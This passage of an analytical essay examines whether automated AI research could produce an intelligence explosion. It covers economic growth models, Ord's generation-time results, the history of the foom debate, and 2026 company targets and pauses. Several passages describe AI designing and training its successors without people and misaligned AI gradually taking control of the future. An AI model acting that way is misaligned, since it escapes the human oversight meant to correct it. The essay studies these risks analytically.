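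Scaling laws are evidence for the optimistic view, since researchers already use small models to predict how large ones will behave. But a technique that improves a small model sometimes doesn't help a large one. Whitfill and Wu's estimates of how well labour can substitute for chips range from hardly at all to quite easily, depending on the assumptions, so the available data can support either side.

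Training data could also run short. Chan and colleagues cite a projection that text from the internet will grow too slowly after 2028 to support even the current rate of progress, and people may be unable to write useful examples for an AI that is better than they are. Reinforcement learning avoids this problem in mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answers. Much of AI research is similar, since an agent can make a change and measure whether training gets faster. Experiments in biology give slower and more expensive feedback. A shortage of data might therefore limit what the resulting AI knew about the rest of the world without stopping AI from speeding up AI research.

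### Cheaper AI and smarter AI

The equation also treats a thousand poor researchers as interchangeable with some smaller number of good ones. Tadepalli finds this implausible because it implies that enough first-year computer-science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. His own model therefore separates progress in efficiency (how much research a chip produces on tasks AI can already do) from progress in capability (the share of research tasks AI can do at all).

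In this model, an explosion requires AI to become both cheaper and more capable. If AI only gets cheaper, laboratories gain vast amounts of labour for the automated tasks, but progress is limited by the people doing the rest. If AI only gets more capable, it takes over more tasks, but a fixed stock of chips has to cover all of them, so each gets less computing power. Each kind of progress therefore has its own version of r, and the lower of the two determines whether an explosion happens.

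For efficiency, Tadepalli estimates that the computing power needed for a given task has recently fallen about 2.5-fold a year, while research staff at the leading laboratories grew about 2.4-fold. The ratio of the two growth rates, on a logarithmic scale, is 1.07. For capability, he uses METR's measurements of the length of tasks AI can complete. He estimates that each doubling of task length automates about 60% of the remaining human work and attributes just under half of the growth in length to software, which gives a ratio of 3.45.

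Taken at face value, both figures pass the test, but a reduction of about 6% would bring efficiency down to the threshold. When Tadepalli varied the inputs across the published evidence, both ratios were above 1 in 49% of 200,000 simulations. He warns against reading this as the probability of an explosion. The more robust result is that efficiency was the weaker of the two in 80% of the simulations.

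So tasks that resist automation may be less of an obstacle than they seem, provided AI keeps taking them over quickly. Chan and colleagues cite a similar theoretical result by Davidson and three economists, in which fast enough automation of both software and hardware research produces an explosion even though some tasks lag behind. Neither result shows which research tasks will be hard to automate, and nobody has good data on that. Tadepalli's model also leaves out the chips needed for experiments, and it treats AI with better judgement than any human researcher as only a more efficient way to do the same task.

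Ord notes that if A in the standard equation is efficiency, a runaway in A is an "efficiency explosion", which yields ever more researchers of the same ability. He regards this as a lower bound, because the researchers could also work on making AI more intelligent and would presumably choose whichever mix worked best. However, AI that costs almost nothing to run may still be poor at work that nobody can score reliably.

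### Why the curve might never turn vertical

Chan and colleagues' calculation treats progress as continuous. By the ninth doubling, efficiency doubles about every two weeks, but a frontier training run can last three months or more. A three-month run would then have to produce about six doublings, a 64-fold gain, unless most improvements came without a new run. Developers can make some improvements to a model after its main training, and more efficient methods need less training to reach a given ability. Chan and colleagues say it is unclear how much these workarounds would help.

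In August 2026 Ord worked out how such delays affect the mathematics. He calls the length of one trip round the loop the generation time. He shows that growth can't become vertical if the generation time has a minimum, because only a finite number of trips fit in before any date and each adds a finite amount. Vertical growth therefore requires the generation time to shrink towards zero.

The generation time also has to shrink fast enough. Ord proves that growth becomes vertical exactly when the generation times add up to a finite total and the gains do not. Even very large gains cannot make up for generation times that shrink too slowly. Suppose that each generation multiplies A by 2^A and that the nth generation takes 1/n years. The sum 1 + ½ + ⅓ + … grows without limit, so the curve never turns vertical. The curve does turn vertical if each generation adds only 1 to A but takes half as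 long as the one before.

Between exponential growth and a vertical line there is a third kind, which the equation with a fixed power p cannot produce. Ord's example is

dA/dt = A log A

Double-exponential growth could arise if A is the number of AI researchers and each one's contribution grows with the logarithm of how many colleagues it has. The logarithm of A then grows exponentially. If A goes from 10 to 100 in one period, it reaches 10,000 in the next and 100 million in the one after. A eventually overtakes any exponential but is still finite on any date. Kurzweil had favoured the same equation. Smooth models need a rather special equation to produce such growth, but with a fixed generation time it is the normal outcome, and even p = 1.2 produces it.

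The hardware loops of the 1980s and 1990s meet Ord's conditions in theory. In Yudkowsky's series, each round takes half as long as the one before, but Moravec found that a much smaller speed-up per round would be enough. If the first round takes two years and the nth generation of machines is n times as fast as the first, ten rounds take almost six years, a thousand take about 15, and the total has no limit. If the nth generation is n² times as fast, infinitely many rounds take about 3.3 years in total. The time a chip spends in the factory rules out a vertical curve in either case.

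A software loop also has minimum times, though shorter ones. Ord thinks the most likely explosion would have several phases. Progress would start out exponential, at the pace of human research. As AI took over, the generation time would fall and growth would be faster than exponential. Once the generation time stopped falling, growth would become exponential again, but much faster than before, and finally level off near some limit.

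An explosion could still be fast. If every round takes three months, and the gains are twofold, fourfold, eightfold and sixteenfold, AI improves about a thousandfold in the first year. Ord points out that even a constant tenfold speed-up would produce a decade of progress each year.

### Three links in the loop

After METR's assessment appeared, Davidson asked how much stronger each link in the loop now looked. In that loop, more capable AI supplies more research labour, more labour adds to total research effort, and more effort produces more capable AI.

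- From capability to labour: much stronger than he had thought. A moderate rise in capability had produced a large rise in useful research labour.
- From labour to total effort: somewhat stronger. Labour had sped up without a matching acceleration in computing power, and progress had still roughly doubled. This counts against economists who expected a shortage of chips to cancel most of the benefit. It does not rule out a shortage that begins to matter a little later, which Davidson had always found more plausible, or a dependence on algorithms that work only at larger scales.
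- From effort to capability: slightly stronger. Some of the recent progress, such as the gains from reinforcement learning, came because improvements were easier to find than expected.

Anyone who doubts that AI caused the acceleration needs another explanation. If improvements were easier to find, the last link in the loop must be stronger than it seemed. Under either explanation, some part of the loop looks stronger than before. But a gain from a new method such as reinforcement learning may not repeat, so it is weaker evidence about the future than a lasting rise in the supply of labour.

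Davidson concluded that an explosion "still could go either way", and said he was less convinced than the *AI 2027* team. Even without an explosion, he expects full automation to make progress two to three times as fast, which he thinks is already more than the world could handle.

### What would settle it

In Tadepalli's simulations, the most valuable number to know is how fast AI is getting cheaper to run at a fixed level of ability. Knowing it would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether an explosion occurs, more than all the other inputs together. An explosion never occurred in the fifth of simulations where efficiency improved most slowly, but occurred in 85% of the fifth where it improved fastest. The published estimates of this rate that he uses range from 9% to more than threefold a year.

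Whitfill and Cunningham think the most uncertain link is how much greater capability speeds up the search for better algorithms. To measure this, outsiders would need to know how companies divide their research budgets among staff, chips for experiments and chips that run AI researchers. Chan and colleagues want governments to consider making companies report such figures. A laboratory could also run a trial, giving some teams more AI labour and others more chips, and compare the results. If extra labour stopped helping after a few months, chips would be the bottleneck.

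Ord would add the generation time, reported separately for pretraining and for later reinforcement learning. He also warns against some popular measures, such as the length of task that AI can complete. That length would become infinite if AI stopped making mistakes on that kind of task, which would be impressive but would not make the AI infinitely intelligent. Rising growth rates also do not prove that a measure will become infinite at some date. An index could grow by 10% one month, 20% the next and 30% the month after, and continue in that way forever without becoming infinite in any month.

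Even perfect records would leave some doubt, because the returns can change as AI improves, and the published estimates of r are so close to 1 that small errors change the conclusion.

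## Why did the favoured mechanism keep changing?

People who expected runaway AI based their arguments on the price of chips in the 1990s, self-rewriting code in the 2000s and research labour in the 2020s. These causes have little in common, yet the predicted result sounded much the same each time. Perhaps people learned from the technology as it developed, or perhaps new people took over the argument and brought their own ways of thinking. It is also possible that people kept the conclusion and replaced the reasons as they became less convincing.

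### What they said changed their minds

Yudkowsky left the clearest record of this change. In 2008 his case for a sudden takeoff rested mostly on self-improvement. In *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate* (2017), he wrote that "you don't even need self-improvement" to get gains that look explosive, and that reality had turned out more extreme than his side's position in the debate.

In a group discussion in September 2021, Yudkowsky said he had been unpleasantly surprised by how simple a design could learn general skills, and by how fast such systems improved with more computing power. He could now imagine AI passing human level in interesting ways without recursive self-improvement or the other "old tricks" he had once thought necessary. It might then stay short of superintelligence for a while. This was a concession, because in 2008 he had expected self-improvement either to die out quickly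 or to explode. But he still thought that an AI well above people in every respect would tend to explode.

Yudkowsky attributed this change to events rather than to his opponents' arguments. In a 2021 conversation, the AI researcher Richard Ngo asked him how far Christiano's arguments for gradual progress had moved him. Yudkowsky could not remember them having any effect, but said he had "shifted a lot over events like Alpha Zero", according to their transcript. Other people drew different lessons from the same events. In a discussion with Cotra and Yudkowsky, Christiano said that Yudkowsky was still overestimating how big a jump AlphaGo had been.

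In August 2022 Cotra, a leading forecaster of scaling, brought her median for transformative AI forward to 2040 and made automated research part of her forecast. One of her reasons for the earlier date was that she had set the bar too high. She had pictured AI that could do nearly everything a remote worker does, but now thought it might be enough to automate most machine-learning research, because that would speed up everything else.

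Hanson's views changed less. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, a review of their debate, finds that by 2011 he had conceded at least part of Yudkowsky's criticism of Cyc. But his wider picture stayed almost the same after neural networks succeeded. In a later statement quoted in *Contra Hanson on AI Risk*, he expected that some time in the next few centuries the whole economy would go through a transition lasting about a decade, and then double every few months or faster.

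The idea that people changed their minds as they learned from technology explains the decline of seed AI well, since Yudkowsky gave this reason and the dates fit. It explains the move to automated research less well, because Davidson and OpenAI had not yet seen an AI do research. Davidson published his model in 2023, and OpenAI set out to build an automated researcher that July, more than a year before anyone had results from RE-Bench. Both were reasonably extrapolating from AIs that could write code.

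### From a mailing list to the laboratories

In the 1990s, runaway AI was mainly a subject for science-fiction writers, roboticists and transhumanists. Yudkowsky, Hanson and Bostrom all posted on the Extropians list. Yudkowsky then co-founded the Singularity Institute, and in 2005 Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, where Hanson became a research associate. The Singularity Institute, by then renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, published the 2013 edition of Hanson and Yudkowsky's debate. Its title page describes Yudkowsky as "the foremost researcher on Friendly AI and recursive self-improvement". Very few other people researched these subjects at the time.

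Funding and companies also linked the groups, which grew out of one another more than they replaced one another. DeepMind's founders met an early investor, Peter Thiel, through the Singularity Institute's 2010 conference. In 2023 Altman credited Yudkowsky with helping DeepMind get funding and playing a critical part in the decision to start OpenAI. Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017 and employed Cotra and Davidson. Christiano worked at OpenAI and then founded the organisation from which METR grew.

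Each group tended to favour a mechanism it had the skills to study. Yudkowsky was a programmer and thought about source code. A foundation deciding how soon to spend its money needed dates, which it could estimate from trends in computing power. Economists had equations for research and growth, and AI companies could watch their own staff at work. This pattern is plausible, though such patterns are easy to find in hindsight. It also doesn't explain why Yudkowsky changed his mind without changing his job, or why AI Impacts was already asking about automated research in 2016. Institutions probably had more influence on which ideas people developed in detail than on who had them first.

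The AI safety community's institutions also affect how strongly agreement among its members counts as evidence. In a 2024 study, Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues argued that the community's web forums, forecasting, research and prize competitions reinforce one another and sustain a shared set of beliefs. Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, observes that many people in AI safety and its neighbouring movements have "coalesced" around the view that automated AI research will soon produce superintelligence. He does not dismiss this view, partly because AI pioneers and people with impressive forecasting records take it seriously.

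Some of the agreement came from a story, *AI 2027*. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2025?* says that the story's massive coverage "definitely shifted the vibes". Because many people had read the same scenario, their judgements were not all independent.

### Was the conclusion fixed?

In 1998 Hanson wrote that he had asked about Vinge's version of the Singularity in particular to avoid an "elephant that becomes all things to all people". Yudkowsky answered that the Singularity was a real event that happens to a civilisation, not an idea belonging to Vinge. He added that if it came about through brain enhancement, his own detailed account of seed AI would be "totally irrelevant", however rational it had seemed. This position is coherent, but it means that no failure of seed AI could have counted as evidence against the Singularity.

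Some mechanisms also disappeared without anyone refuting them. Later writers mostly stopped mentioning Vinge's idea that the Internet might wake up. Neither Davidson's model nor *AI 2027* includes it or explains why it was wrong. As language models improved, brain emulation faded in much the same way.

The strongest evidence against the view that people were merely defending a fixed belief is that they also weakened the conclusion. Luuk (2026) quotes the older claims word for word in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* to make clear what he was disputing. In 2008 Yudkowsky wrote that self-improvement would reach superintelligence in "weeks or less" once it passed a critical point. Davidson's median estimate in 2023 for going from 20% to full automation was about three years. Many people also gave up the idea that one project would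 surprise everyone else.

The broader belief that AI is dangerous enough to deserve priority survived the changes in mechanism. *A shift in arguments for AI risk* (Adamczewski, 2019) shows how this happened. Bostrom's 2014 case relied on a sudden jump in capability. Without one, it is harder to argue that a single system could overpower all the others, or that people would have no chance to learn from earlier failures. Christiano and Katja Grace, who runs AI Impacts, dropped the assumption of a jump but kept the worry that AI with the wrong goals would gradually take control of the future.

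Adamczewski noted that advocates had usually set out the newer arguments in less detail than the old ones, and that it was often unclear which argument motivated them. Readers discussing Adamczewski's essay offered two innocent explanations. People with other worries might have joined the community, and many members might always have thought a jump unlikely but worth preparing for. Both could be true. But if people keep the same priorities after giving up a main premise, it is fair to ask what those priorities were based on.

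Replacing a mechanism does not always mean the underlying claim is wrong. In 1912 Alfred Wegener proposed that the continents move. He was right, but the forces he suggested were far too weak to move them. Geologists accepted the movement in the 1960s because of new evidence from the ocean floor, not because someone had thought of a better force. Until 2026, believers in runaway AI had proposed mechanisms but had no comparable evidence.

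### Sixty years without an explosion

The critic El Louadi (2025) argues in *Humanity in the Age of AI* that, sixty years after Good's paper, the record contained "exactly zero instances" of what he described. El Louadi adds that self-improvement experiments had produced modest gains and then stalled, and that people, not models, had conceived every major design advance from 2023 to 2025. El Louadi concludes that everyone should be more sceptical, and that talk of superintelligence distracts from lost jobs and the concentration of power in a few companies.

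He reports that yearly gains on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, fell from 16.1 points to 3.6 between 2021 and 2025 while research spending rose almost fivefold. This is weak evidence, because gains on any exam shrink as scores near the maximum. His point about who makes the discoveries is better. METR's later findings weaken it only partly, since AI now speeds up the research but still cannot make the most important contributions to training on its own.

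Defenders can reply that Good's core claim never depended on any one mechanism. He said what would happen once a machine surpassed people at designing machines. No such machine existed during those sixty years, so the absence of runaway AI in that time does not refute his claim.

This reply defends Good's conditional claim, but not the dates people attached to it. The sooner someone expected an explosion, the more its absence should lower their confidence in the claim. Suppose a person in 1965 gave Good's claim a 50% chance of being true. If they also thought that a true claim would have led to an explosion by 2025 with 50% probability, the absence of one should lower their confidence to 33%. If they had put that probability at only 10%, their confidence should fall to about 47%. The critics' charge is therefore much stronger against someone who expected seed AI by 2010 than against someone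 who always thought the ingredients were decades away.

### A wider meaning

By 2026 defenders could also say that recursive self-improvement had begun, partly because the term had broadened. For Yudkowsky it had meant a program that rewrites itself. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, says it starts when an AI is smart enough to develop its own successor. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, used the term more broadly still. According to the summary of his essay in *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models* (Ball, 2026), he meant AI systems getting better at building the next generation of AI systems, and he said this was already happening across the industry.

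| What "recursive self-improvement" means | Had it happened by December 2026? |
|---|---|
| One program rewrites its own code, without help, until it passes human level | No |
| A program becomes better at improving itself | In limited settings |
| An AI designs and trains its successor without people | No |
| AI gets better at helping people build the next AI | Yes |

The last meaning is so easy to satisfy that satisfying it is little evidence of a runaway. Engelbart's team nearly satisfied it in 1968, without AI.

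The change makes sense because laboratories, not solitary programs, build AI. But someone can now establish that recursive self-improvement has begun in the wide sense, then mistakenly draw the conclusion people drew from the narrow one. Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, asks what the "self" is supposed to be. In the company version it includes researchers, chip suppliers and investors, any of whom could slow the loop. Amodei restored some of the distinction in November, when he wrote of preventing "full" recursive self-improvement.

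### When the forecasters are the builders

For decades most people who wrote about recursive self-improvement treated it as a danger or a distant prospect. In April 2026 it had its own workshop at the International Conference on Learning Representations, one of the main machine-learning conferences, where the organisers expected more than 500 people. David Krueger, a co-author of the interview study by Field and colleagues, told Foom that this was "unconscionable", and that researchers were treating the subject like an arcane mathematical problem. Mingchen Zhuge, one of the organisers, agreed that they could have emphasised safety more. He said the field was at an early stage and they wanted to encourage many approaches.

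Companies have also set themselves dates. In October 2025 Altman set OpenAI the goals of having an automated research intern by September 2026 and a fully automated AI researcher by March 2028. The company says it has met the first. Such targets make forecasts partly self-fulfilling, as happened when chipmakers planned their work around Moore's law. If a laboratory believes that automated research matters most, it trains its models to code and run experiments, and they get better at both. This can help the mechanism pass the first two tests. Targets alone cannot make doublings shorter, because that depends on the returns to research.

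The claim also has commercial value. According to Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026), Anthropic warned in June that AI might build its own successors within two years, days after reportedly filing for a share offering at a valuation of nearly $1 trillion. METR's assessment appeared two weeks before the shares began trading. When Amodei called for mandatory tests of automated research the same month, Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted that critics would accuse the company of trying to lock in its lead or using frightening scenarios as marketing.

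The timing does not show that the claim is false. But when a company says its AI is speeding up AI research, the statement is both a warning to governments and a promise to investors, so it reveals little about the company's motive on its own. Restraint that costs money is better evidence of what managers believe. In November, Anthropic delayed its next large training run by at least six weeks, according to Lotz (2026), *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*.

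Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposed legal speed limits on self-improvement, though he still considered a complete halt infeasible and undesirable. He also acknowledged a tension in Anthropic's strategy, since being ahead gives a company more influence over how others behave but accelerates the field.

As an experiment, Anthropic will also wait 14 days before it uses each new frontier model for research on making models more capable. The wait makes sense only if each new model helps build the next one faster. If a model takes three months to develop, the wait adds about 16% to that time. If development shrank to four weeks, it would add 50%.

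A fixed wait also sets a minimum generation time, so by Ord's result it would keep growth from becoming vertical. With 14 days between models, a company could complete at most 26 rounds a year. That limit applies only to loops that require a new frontier model, since researchers can keep using the old one during the wait, and it does not apply to rivals. An explosion would also still be possible. If each of the 26 rounds doubled capability, capability would grow 67-million-fold in a year.
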